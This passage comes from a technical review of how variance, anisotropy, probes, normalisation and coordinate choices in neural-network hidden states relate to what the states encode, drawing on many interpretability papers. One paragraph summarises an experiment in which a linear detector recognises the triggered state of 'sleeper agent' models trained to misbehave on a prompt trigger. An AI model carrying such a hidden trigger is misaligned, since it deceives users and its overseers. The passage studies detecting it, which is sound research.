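As in the two-direction code, a direction with a smaller share of the variance can give a more accurate probe. Suppose that half of the statements are true, that the averages of the true and false statements lie $m$ apart along $w$, and that each group has a standard deviation of $s$ along $w$. The variance along $w$ is then $s^2+m^2/4$. If both groups follow a normal distribution, the accuracy of the best threshold depends only on the ratio $m/s$. With $m=4$ and $s=1$, the variance is 5 and the accuracy is 98%. With $m=4$ and $s=10$, the variance is 104 but the accuracy is only 58%. In a layer with a total variance of 500, the direction with 98% accuracy would have a share of 1%, and the direction with 58% accuracy would have a share of 21%.

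Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report these shares for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They gave the model nine kinds of true and false statements, took the residual stream at the final full stop, and trained a separate probe for each kind. The table shows layer 25 of 32, and its last column describes how well true and false statements separate there.

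| Kind of statement | Share along the truth direction | Largest share perpendicular to it | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 17.01% | 29.25% | Clear |
| A city is not in a country | 13.62% | 8.51% | Clear |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 29.30% | 18.46% | Clear |
| How many of 2 cities are in a country | 3.28% | 11.63% | Good |
| How many of 5 cities are in a country | 1.12% | 42.63% | Poor |
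| Two such counts over 6 cities | 1.06% | 34.75% | Poor |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.01% | 32.56% | Good |
| Arithmetic with two operations | 0.67% | 35.95% | Poor |
| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.49% | 28.17% | Poor |

For arithmetic with one operation, a property is readable in a low-variance direction. The probe works well on new sums, although its direction accounts for about 1% of the variance and another direction accounts for 33%. The other four small shares are not good examples of this, because the probes for those statements work much less well. For example, the double count over six cities has almost the same share as the simple sums, but its true and false statements are nearly indistinguishable in the projection.

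Kinds with a larger share of the variance also tend to separate better. All those with a share above 3% separate well, while four of the five with a share near or below 1% do not. A 1% share is small compared with the leading directions, but it is still about 40 times the average share over 4,096 dimensions.

The shares depend heavily on the choice of texts. The simple city statements differ mainly in the names and in whether they are true, so truth can account for much of the variance. In a more varied collection of texts, the same direction would probably account for a much smaller share.

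A probe's direction can also have a small share of the variance because of how probes work. Suppose the signals $a$ and $b$ from the two-direction code, each $+1$ or $-1$, are encoded as the state $(10a+b,\;10a)$. A probe recovers $b$ by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, and its direction has only 0.25% of the variance. But changing $b$ moves the state along the first axis, which has just over 50%. A good probe points away from directions in which other things vary, so its direction may have little variance even if the feature moves states along a direction with a lot. The measure that Lampinen and colleagues used in their controlled experiments avoids this problem because it gives the variance that the feature itself accounts for, which is 0.5% in this example.

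### What low-variance components add

A more direct way to test low-variance components is to add them one after another and see whether a classifier improves. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) did this with a ResNet-18 trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. At each block they rescaled the activations to equal variance, kept the leading principal components, and trained three classifiers on them: a linear one, one that took a vote among the ten nearest training images, and one that chose the class with the nearest average.

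Up to the fourth of the eight blocks, the linear classifier kept improving on test images until it had all the components. The nearest-average classifier stopped improving after about 100 components, and the nearest-neighbour classifier got worse. The test images were new, so overfitting can't explain the linear classifier's gains. The low-variance components contained information about the class, but only the linear classifier could use it.

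The likely reason is that a linear classifier can give a large weight to a low-variance component. Distance-based methods don't reweight components, so a low-variance component has little influence even if it is informative, and hundreds of uninformative components can outweigh it. A linear classifier can therefore use information in a layer's low-variance directions even when distance-based methods cannot.

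From the fifth block onward, however, about ten components were enough for all three classifiers, and in most of these blocks two or three gave 90% of the network's accuracy. Harley and colleagues attribute this to the network pulling the images of each class close to a single point. Once the network has nearly finished its classification, the leading components contain almost everything about the class. Even then, the components needed for 90% of the accuracy accounted for only 20–40% of the variance, so a rule that keeps 90% of the variance would have kept far more components than the classifiers needed.

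### Where high variance predicts the label

Some language models fit the ordinary intuition about variance well. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They looked for outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates whose variance is at least five times the average. The largest outlier dimension had a variance of about 3,500 in GPT-2 and about 5 in BERT, an early Google model.

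For GPT-2, applying a threshold to the single coordinate with the highest variance worked almost as well as using the full model, with an average accuracy across tasks of 79.7% compared with 81.9%. On one task, judging whether a sentence answers a question, Pythia-410M was as accurate with that coordinate alone as with the full model. When each coordinate was tested separately, accuracy correlated strongly with variance.

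The result varied between models and tasks. Pythia-410M fell from 71.9% to 47.7% on a task about logical implication, which is below chance. BERT fell from 90.1% to 69.7% on the question task. Rudman and colleagues report this as a loss of 22.7%, but guessing would score about 50%, so BERT lost about half of its advantage over guessing. BERT's fifth-largest outlier alone was nearly as accurate as the full model, so the coordinate with the most variance was not always the best one to use.

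These models had just been trained to produce the label that the researchers then looked for. This training pushes the two classes apart, which increases $m$ and so raises both accuracy and variance. The late blocks of the image network are similar. A middle layer of a general language model, by contrast, contributes to many different predictions, so we have less reason to expect any one of them to dominate the variance. The test also covered only single coordinates, and a direction that combines many coordinates could have little variance and still separate the labels.

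Evidence for high variance also comes from models other than fine-tuned classifiers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes an experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector recognised the triggered state with an AUROC above 99%. (The AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.) The experimenters thought the detector worked because triggered and untriggered states lay so far apart that many directions would separate them.

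Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that high-level meaning occupies low-dimensional subspaces in 11 language models. This fits the view that a few dimensions can hold a lot of information, but it does not show that those dimensions have high variance, because a low-dimensional subspace can also have low variance.

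### What a probe's success proves

If a probe predicts a property on texts it was not trained on, the states contain information that the probe can use to predict it, but that information may concern a correlate of the property. Poulis and colleagues found that, in layers 4 to 10 of Llama, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true statements of this kind from false ones almost perfectly. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to zero, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together would do this, because a match makes the plain statement true and the negated one false. Someone who tested only plain statements would have concluded that the layer 4 probe detected truth. In the middle layers, the same training produced a probe that handled both kinds of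 statement.

Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on 700 to 1,400 statements in a space of 4,096 dimensions. By Cover's theorem, a hyperplane can separate that many points in general position under any labels, even random ones. Perfect accuracy on the training statements would therefore prove nothing, so the evidence comes entirely from accuracy on held-out statements.

Held-out texts don't remove every doubt about what the probe itself contributes. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, an idea they credit to Hewitt and Liang, in which the experimenter replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the same kind of probe again. The selectivity of the probe is

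$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose a probe is trained to predict each word's part of speech and, for comparison, a random label that the word keeps in every sentence. It can predict the random labels in new sentences only by memorising each word's label. If it scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the random labels, it may well have memorised the parts of speech too. The 97% would be much more convincing if the probe scored 60% on the random labels.

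A more powerful probe makes the problem worse. If the state determines the text, a probe of unlimited power could reconstruct the text and work out the answer from it. It would succeed at every layer on every property that the text determines, so its success would not show anything about what the model had computed. Barez and colleagues therefore advise using the simplest probe that works. They also describe a measure, based on minimum description length, that weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

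### What a failed probe leaves open

Whether the equation "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" is correct depends only on its text. If the last hidden state determines the text, it also contains the full bit of Shannon information about correctness. Missing Shannon information is therefore not a good explanation for why linear probes did poorly on equations of this kind.

The probe's accuracy may have been low because the model never worked out the answer, because it stored the result at another position or in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or because 700 training examples were too few to find the right direction. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the information might be nonlinear or distributed, and they did not test whether the model itself could judge the equations. Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

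Readouts of the same form can give very different results. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) applied the final readout of the language model Mistral 7B to the states after block 15, about halfway through, and it chose the same next token as the full model only 5.5% of the time. A readout of the same form, trained for 500 steps at that depth, agreed with the full model 30.2% of the time. Both readouts received the same states, so the low score came from using a readout made for another layer.

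### Small components with large effects

Researchers have to change a model's state to learn whether the model uses the information a probe finds there. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic, which also makes Claude. They also measured how much of the variance the changed part of the state accounted for.

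Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. Moving a state a short way along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later in the text. To find these directions at a given layer, they calculated how small changes in the layer's states affect the final-layer states, averaged the result over 1,000 prompts, and multiplied it by the model's output matrix.

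Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that can be built from a few of these token directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. Because each state uses only a few directions, the J-space is a union of many narrow cones rather than a linear subspace. All the token directions together may span the whole space, since there are more tokens than dimensions. The relevant share is therefore the part of the variance that the best combination of a few token directions can reproduce. After subtracting what the same number of random directions would reproduce, they found that this share never exceeded 10%.

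To test whether the small J-space component mattered, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They computed a vector for each concept and split it into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component made up a median of 6–7% of the vector's squared length. The researchers then swapped the model's chosen concept for another.

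| What they swapped | New concept among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The token directions themselves | 88% of trials |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remaining 93% or so | 5% |

They rescaled all the changes to the same size before comparing them. The J-space component has 6.5% of the original vector's squared length, and so only about a quarter of its length. Rescaling therefore made this component nearly four times as large relative to the remainder as it is in the original vector. The experiment shows that a change of a given size has far more effect in some directions than in others, but not that the J-space component has more effect than the remainder at its natural size.

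A second experiment tested reasoning with an unspoken intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the spider. On 90 such prompts, swapping the J-space component of the intermediate concept's vector changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of cases. That component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the rest of the vector worked in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers held the J-space coordinates fixed so that later layers could not restore the concept there.

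Gurnee and colleagues chose the token directions for their effect on the model's words, so it is unsurprising that these directions affect its output. Their effect on the intermediate steps of its reasoning was less predictable. Because the directions were selected this way, the result is a counterexample, like those from the toy networks, and not evidence that low-variance directions are generally this influential. The results also come from Anthropic's research on its own models.

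Another of their experiments tested whether the model uses the information that the lens can read. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named French as the language of the passage and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore relied on that particular encoding of the language only for some tasks.

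The lens could also miss information that the model was using. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so something in its states must have tracked line length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked the model how many characters were in a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the answer. An analyst who relied on the lens during the first task would have wrongly concluded that the model was not tracking line length.

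Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active token directions at every position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, but sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. How much a component matters therefore depends on the task used to test it.

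### Keeping only the leading components

If information were concentrated in the high-variance directions, a model should work almost normally without the low-variance ones. Salfati tested this on GPT-2, whose states have 768 dimensions, by projecting the residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 onto its leading principal components. He measured the damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 47 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely ones. The last column below gives the change in bits.

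| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Extra bits of loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.6 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 3.5 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 6.2 |

Discarding 0.1% of the variance tripled the language model's perplexity. The toy networks of Lampinen and colleagues lost a feature in the same way. An analyst who kept only enough components to explain 95% of the variance would be studying a language model that can barely predict text.

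The exact numbers warrant caution. Salfati works for a company, fraQtl AI Research, and the finding supports his companion paper's case for compressing models by storing numbers less precisely instead of dropping dimensions. He fitted the components on 8,192 tokens and measured perplexity on 16 samples of text, although he recommends at least 1,000 samples for evaluating a model before deployment. A tripling of perplexity is too large to come from sampling alone, but a figure such as 145 could easily change with more text.

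A more serious problem is that the projection gives later layers inputs that never occurred in training. Some of the damage may come from this mismatch rather than from losing what the discarded directions encoded. Another of Salfati's experiments shows how large the effect of a mismatch can be. He replaced whole blocks with linear approximations, one after another, and each replacement altered the inputs to the next block. After five replacements, the approximations were much less accurate and perplexity had risen by 151.

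Removing 0.1% of the variance could change the states enough to matter. Two dimensions hold 90% of the variance after block 3, so the discarded 0.1% is at least 1% of the variance outside them. Removing it therefore moves the states by about a tenth of their typical distance from the average, leaving those two dimensions out of both measurements. A useful control would be to move the states by the same distance in random directions. If that raised perplexity much less, it would be hard to attribute the original rise to the size of the disturbance.

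The table also shows only that low-variance directions are necessary, which is a narrower conclusion than Salfati's title. To show that high-variance directions are unimportant, he would have to remove the leading eight and keep the other 760. Rudman and colleagues mention earlier studies in which removing outlier dimensions badly damaged a model, so the high-variance directions may be necessary as well.

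In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 leading principal components after block 15 with the 128 directions that correlate best with the final block's output, and found an overlap of 4%. He describes the two sets as almost completely uncorrelated. If overlap means the average squared cosine, two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%. In that case, the principal components pick out the predictive directions about as well as random directions would.

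He also added a small amount of noise along each principal component of GPT-2 and found that the predictions were about equally sensitive to all of them. He defines the importance of a direction as its variance times the predictions' sensitivity to it, and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is uniform, this formula makes importance proportional to variance, and two dimensions would have 90% of it. The projection experiment is better evidence than the formula, because sensitivity to a little noise doesn't necessarily predict the effect of removing all variation along a direction, particularly if the large variation comes from a few unusual tokens.

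### Necessary values that say nothing about the input

Massive activations are a likely source of such variation. These are enormous values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, usually the first token of the text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2024) set a handful of these values to zero while the model was running, and its predictions collapsed. The model worked about as well as before when they instead replaced the same values with their averages over many texts.

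A constant carries no Shannon information about the text, because it is the same whatever the text says. The model still worked when the values were replaced with their averages, which shows that its performance depended on the values being large but hardly at all on how they differed between texts. Setting them to zero, without the test using averages, would have wrongly suggested that these coordinates contained essential information about the input, when they work more like a fixed setting that later layers depend on. The large values can still dominate the variance across tokens, because the few tokens that have them lie so far from all the others.

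Replacing a component's output with its average can harm a model's predictions. Salfati tested this on the MLP in the last block of Mistral 7B. Skipping the MLP raised perplexity by 3.05, and replacing its output with the average raised it by 4.51. He concludes that the value of this MLP lies in how its output varies from token to token. This explains why the average was a poor substitute, but not why using it was worse than skipping the MLP.

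## How the choice of metric and coordinates changes the geometry

A constant added to every hidden state carries no information about the text, but it can transform a layer's geometry. Suppose the states have length 1 and point evenly in all directions of a 4,096-dimensional space, so that the average cosine between them is 0. Now add the same vector $m$, of length 3, to every state. For two states $u$ and $v$,

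$$\cos(u+m,\,v+m)=\frac{u\cdot v+u\cdot m+v\cdot m+9}{\lVert u+m\rVert\,\lVert v+m\rVert}\approx\frac{9}{10}.$$

Random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, so the first three terms of the numerator are close to 0 and each length is close to $\sqrt{10}$. The mean cosine rises from 0 to about 0.9, and the matrix-based entropy, computed without centring, falls from 12 bits to about 1.7. But subtracting $m$ recovers every original state, so the states carry as much information about the input as before. The distances between states are also unchanged, so ID estimates and the participation ratio stay the same.

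### Which measures survive which changes

An analyst can copy a model's hidden states and shift, rotate, stretch or bend the copies without changing the model. The table shows which quantities stay the same under five such transformations.

| Quantity | Shift of the mean | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Rescaling single directions | Smooth invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
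| ID estimate from distances between neighbours | Same | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Effective dimension | Same | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Mean cosine; matrix-based entropy without centring | Can change | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Largest share of variance in one coordinate | Same | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Shannon information about the text | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
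| Accuracy of the best linear probe | Same | Same | Same | Same | Can change |

The entries assume that every direction is scaled by a nonzero factor, that the smooth map has a smooth inverse, and that the probe has a constant term and no penalty on large weights. They also assume exact arithmetic, because rounding can lose information when a change packs states closely together.

Intrinsic dimension (ID) does not measure information, even though it has the same row in the table as Shannon information. Folding a wire in half merges its points in pairs, which loses information, but the wire's ID remains 1.

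Rescaling the coordinates doesn't change which labellings linear probes can separate, because adjusting the probes' weights compensates for it, but bending the space can. The map $(x,y,z)\mapsto(x,\,y+x^2,\,z+x^3)$ is smooth, and subtracting the added terms undoes it. It turns the straight line $(t,0,0)$ into the moment curve $(t,t^2,t^3)$, where linear probes can separate more labellings than on the line.

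### Whitening

Rescaling the two-direction code $(10a,\,0.1b)$ to equal variances raises its participation ratio from 1.0002 to 2 without adding any information. Whitening does the same to a whole layer by rotating the states onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation. Full whitening gives every layer whose states vary in all $d$ directions a participation ratio of exactly $d$, so a profile of effective dimension across layers becomes flat. The rises and falls in such a profile therefore depend on the choice not to whiten.

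Analysts usually limit how far they stretch the smallest components, to avoid dividing by nearly zero. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, add a ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue to every eigenvalue before dividing by the square root. On the two-direction code, that addition equals the variance of the second signal and makes the participation ratio 1.8 instead of 2, so the measured dimension depends partly on how much is added.

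### Rogue dimensions

Researchers found something similar to this constant offset in transformers from 2018 and 2019. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768-dimensional states, in *All Bark and No Bite*. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed to the mean cosine. Between one and five coordinates, which they called "rogue dimensions", contributed most of it. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate contributed about 99%.

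In XLNet's last layer, the leading coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate had been exactly 180 for every token, it alone would have produced a mean cosine similarity of nearly 0.99, but it varied a great deal. Without it, the cosines between tokens explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones, so the original cosines depended almost entirely on one coordinate out of 768.

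Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the models depended on these coordinates by setting them to zero, one at a time, in the last four layers. This barely changed the predictions in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The mismatch between cosine similarity and behaviour was smaller in BERT. The result does not extend to earlier layers, where zeroing massive activations can ruin a model.

Timkey and van Schijndel also compared cosines between words with human judgments of similarity, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures put all pairs in the same order. The agreement dropped in the late layers, and earlier researchers had concluded that those layers represented word meaning poorly. They then standardised the states by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After that, the late layers agreed with human judgments at least as well as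 the middle layers did. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue coordinates still had enormous variance.

Standardising is reversible, so it can't have added information about meaning to the late layers. The information was already there, in a form that cosine similarity captured poorly.

### Is anisotropy unavoidable in transformers?

Some researchers argued that the narrow cone forms because language model training pushes the vectors of rare tokens in a common direction, and that subtracting the average vector leaves a nearly even spread. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested models to which this explanation should not apply. Models that read characters or bytes were also anisotropic, as were speech transformers, in which every layer had a mean cosine of at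 least 0.2. Results for image transformers varied more, and one, MiT, was close to isotropic. Most convolutional image networks, which have no attention, were isotropic.

The proposed cause is attention, which compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from others. Attention is sharp when most of its weight goes to a few positions. Godey and colleagues added the same vector to every input of an untrained transformer block and found that attention became sharper as that vector got longer. In BERT models, they found that the average query and key lined up during training, in the same or opposite directions, while attention sharpened.

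The alignment of the average query and average key cannot by itself make attention sharper. Write a query as $\bar q+\delta q$ and a key as $\bar k+\delta k$, where the bars mark averages. Their dot product contains $\bar q\cdot\bar k$, which is the same for every key, and adding a constant to all scores does not change the attention weights. Any sharpening must come from the other terms, such as $\bar q\cdot\delta k$, in which a long average query magnifies differences between keys. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they have not shown that sharp attention requires anisotropy. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they write only that anisotropy "might actually be inherent" to transformers.

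Machina and Mercer (2024) report in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large models in Pythia, a family of open models built for research, have isotropic embedding spaces. If so, anisotropy is common in transformers but not inevitable. However, Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 95.7% of the variance in the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, which seems far from isotropic.

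Both findings could be true, because variance depends on the lengths of the states, while mean cosine depends only on their directions. Suppose that 99 of every 100 tokens have states of length 1 spread evenly over all directions, and the hundredth has a state of length 47 in a fixed direction. That direction then holds 95.7% of the variance, which indicates extreme anisotropy. But two tokens drawn at random both have long states only once in 10,000 draws, so the mean cosine is about 0.0001, which indicates almost no anisotropy.

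The dominant direction in Pythia seems to come from training. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component accounted for about 4–5% of the variance in every layer of three untrained copies of the smaller Pythia-160M, compared with over 90% in the middle layers of the trained model. This is consistent with the experiment on untrained blocks, because centring removes a shared offset before the variance is computed.

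### Tasks under strong anisotropy

Cosine can still rank pairs of states by similarity when the mean cosine is close to 1, and many tasks need only that ranking. In the opening example, if $m$ is exactly perpendicular to two states with cosine $c$, their new cosine is $(9+c)/10$. All cosines now lie between 0.8 and 1, in the same order as before.

In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) studied how linguists documenting a language could find every recording that contains a given word without transcribing them all. They searched 1,000 Spanish sentences for 30 words, using ten spoken examples of each word as queries. Their speech model, XLSR-53, has a few huge coordinates in most of its layers. An alignment algorithm matched each query to the sentences by the cosines between the model's vectors for short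 slices of sound.

Of the top ten sentences, 54.7% contained the word, compared with 16.8% for a standard description of the sound spectrum. One of the hits was normally the recording the query came from. Without it, about 4.5 of the other nine sentences contained the word, against 0.7 for the baseline. These scores use the best layer for each setting, but the search also worked in the last layers, where the cosines hardly varied. The most anisotropic layers did not perform worst, and performance dropped sharply in layers 15 to 17 for no reason that Rosina Fernandez and colleagues could find. The paper's formula for anisotropy is one minus the mean cosine, although the paper treats high values as anisotropic. Its overall figure of 0.46 implies a mean cosine of about a half whichever was intended.

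Anisotropy can still make cosine a poor similarity metric. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 similarity metrics on 19 text encoders and seven datasets, and called an encoder "crowded" if a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. The best alternative beat cosine by 0.055 in Spearman correlation on the nine crowded encoders, but by a negligible 0.001 on the other ten. A single rank-based metric did nearly as well as the best alternative. It replaces each entry of a vector by its rank within that vector, so a giant coordinate counts only as the largest one.

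GPT-2 was the extreme case. One coordinate held 41% of the variance, the average cosine between two random sentences was 0.996, and the best alternative beat cosine by 0.148, or 59%. The encoder and its states were the same for both measures. Ranking improved the similarity scores even though it discards information, since many different vectors have the same ranks.

Parupudi then deleted the ten leading principal directions from each encoder. On the crowded encoders, cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Deleting ten random directions shrank it by only about 10%. On the well-spread encoders, deleting the leading directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, so removing high-variance directions does not always help.

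The well-spread encoders scored far higher overall, averaging 0.602 for cosine. Most of them had been trained specifically so that cosine would match similarity, while most of the crowded ones were ordinary language models. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of spread from that of the training, and it can't show that the well-spread encoders hold more information about meaning.

### Changes of coordinates inside the model

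The rank metric depends on the coordinates, since rotating two vectors can change how their entries rank. This dependence matters because the model's coordinates are largely arbitrary.

Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides a hidden state $h$ by the root mean square of its entries before the next attention or MLP block receives it. RMSNorm also has a learned scale factor for each coordinate, which we first have to move into the weight matrix $W$ that follows. A rotation $R$ preserves length, so normalising $hR$ gives the normalised version of $h$, rotated by $R$. Replacing $W$ with $R^\top W$ then cancels the rotation, because $hRR^\top W=hW$. If we also rotate everything that the model writes to the residual stream, the new model has different hidden states but the same output for every text.

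A fixed matrix can also compensate for uniform scaling, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that keeps RMSNorm from dividing by zero. Shifting the mean or rescaling single directions generally changes the lengths of different states by different factors, which no fixed matrix can compensate for.

Older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of a state's own entries. Only rotations that leave the all-ones direction in place are then harmless, but the states can also change along that direction without affecting the output. For example, adding 1,000 to every entry of GPT-2's position codes would not change the output in exact arithmetic, because LayerNorm would remove the addition each time, but it would bring the mean cosine close to 1 in every layer before the final normalisation. Greatly magnifying the states' variation along that direction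 would also preserve the output while pushing the participation ratio towards 1. For these models, it makes sense to subtract each state's own average before measuring anything.

In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) used such rotations to test parallel analysis, a way of deciding how many principal components to keep. The method repeatedly shuffles the values of each coordinate independently across tokens, which destroys the correlations between coordinates. It then keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data usually produce.

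Rotating the states doesn't change the shape of the cloud or the variances of its principal components, but it can change how many components the method keeps, because it changes the variances after shuffling. Suppose that all the variation lies along one direction. If this direction is a coordinate axis, shuffling the coordinate doesn't change its variance, so the real component has no more variance than the shuffled one and the method keeps no components. Rotating the states so that the direction becomes $(2/3,\,2/3,\,-1/3)$ splits the variance over three coordinates in shares of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. With enough tokens, the leading component after shuffling has only about 4/9 of the original variance, so the method keeps one component.

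In four small RMSNorm models, Karasan rotated the states for 1,200 passages and confirmed that the models' behaviour did not change. The principal variances all stayed the same up to numerical error, but the number of components changed for 1,141 of the passages. The original and rotated states were analysed with the same random shuffles, so chance can't account for the difference.

The changes were often small. In the main experiments, which also standardised each coordinate and added a LayerNorm model, the typical count was 39 and the typical change was 2. A score based on the selected components classified passages by whether they contained the evidence for an answer. In the median comparison, its classification still changed in 26% of cases. Standardising is also sensitive to rotation, because rotating the cloud changes the coordinates being standardised. The correction that worked for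 Timkey and van Schijndel therefore depends on the particular coordinates a model uses.

Karasan's result covers one selection method and five small models. Scores built from inner products between states, which rotation cannot alter, changed by less than one part in ten million and distinguished the passages about equally well. Rotation also leaves mean cosine, the participation ratio and distance-based ID estimates unchanged. The study is therefore a good reason to distrust component counts from parallel analysis, but not geometry profiles in general.

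### From 64% to 6% in one step

A defender of geometry profiles could reply that the metrics are not arbitrary. When an analyst rescales or bends the states, only a copy changes. The model's weights respond strongly to some directions and weakly to others, and in RMSNorm models the model's function fixes the coordinates up to rotation and scale. On this view, an analyst should measure the states as the model uses them.

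This principle is reasonable, but applying it can reverse the result. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance explained by the first principal component at each stage of Pythia-160M, using about 65,000 token states from 88 articles.

| Stage | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 5.0% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% |
| Layer 11, the last | 64.0% |
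| After the final normalisation | 6.0% |

The final readout receives the states in the bottom row. The participation ratio is at most 2.4 when the first component has 64% of the variance, and at least 16.7 when it has 6%. Effective dimension therefore rose by a factor of at least about seven, even though the step computes each new state from the old one alone and so cannot add Shannon information about the text.

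Normalisation can change the geometry of a layer because it gives all states a similar length. In the example with one long state per hundred tokens, dividing every state by its length reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 95.7% to about 1%.

The dominant component often contains little of the information one might want about a token. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, it held 99.9% of the variance, but a linear regression on it explained essentially none of the variation in how common the current token is. A regression on the rest of the state explained 92%, as much as a regression on the full state. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing the dominant component mattered more. Regression on the full state explained 55% of the variation in how surprising the next token is, and this fell to 19% without the component.

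A score weighted by variance can hide large errors outside the directions with the most variance. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a hidden state from a few learned directions. The autoencoders for Qwen reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

But Qwen's performance does depend on its first component. When Delisle and Tan held the component at its average value, perplexity rose from 13 to about 4,600. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose from 13 to 100, and returned to 13 when they used a separate average for each position in the text. Llama's performance evidently depends on how the component varies with position and hardly at all on the rest of its variation, much as in the earlier experiment that replaced massive activations with their averages.

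Some metrics are better justified than others. For a part of the model whose input matrix is $W$, the relevant distance between two states is $\lVert (N(h)-N(h'))W\rVert$, where $N$ is the normalisation. A low-variance direction contributes a lot to this distance if $W$ gives it large weights. But each attention head has its own matrices and the MLP has another, so a single layer has many relevant distances, each with its own effective dimension, and the participation ratio of the raw residual stream does not measure any of these dimensions.

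## How the choice of tokens, sample and estimator changes the geometry

A geometry profile depends on which hidden states the analyst measures, even when the metric and the coordinates are fixed. When the points are the tokens of a single text, one token can almost entirely determine the result.

### One token out of 512

In many language models, the first token of the text acquires a massive activation after a few layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that this is enough to produce high anisotropy and low matrix-based entropy. Let $\mathbf X$ have one row per token. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's state $x_0$, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other states. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $R$ that lies along the direction of $x_0$. Then the largest singular value satisfies

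$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R.$$

The number $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest total squared length that the states have along any single direction. Along the direction of $x_0$, the first token contributes $M$ and the others contribute $\alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2$ is at least $M+\alpha R$. Dividing by the total, $M+R$, shows that the anisotropy is at least $(M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$.

Suppose a text has 512 tokens. The first has a squared length of 10,000, the other 511 have a squared length of 1, and all 511 are perpendicular to the first. Then $\alpha=0$, and the first token's direction has $10{,}000/10{,}511$, or 95.1%, of the total. The matrix-based entropy of the layer, in nats, is

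$$H(\mathbf X)\approx 0.19+0.049\,H_{\text{rest}},$$

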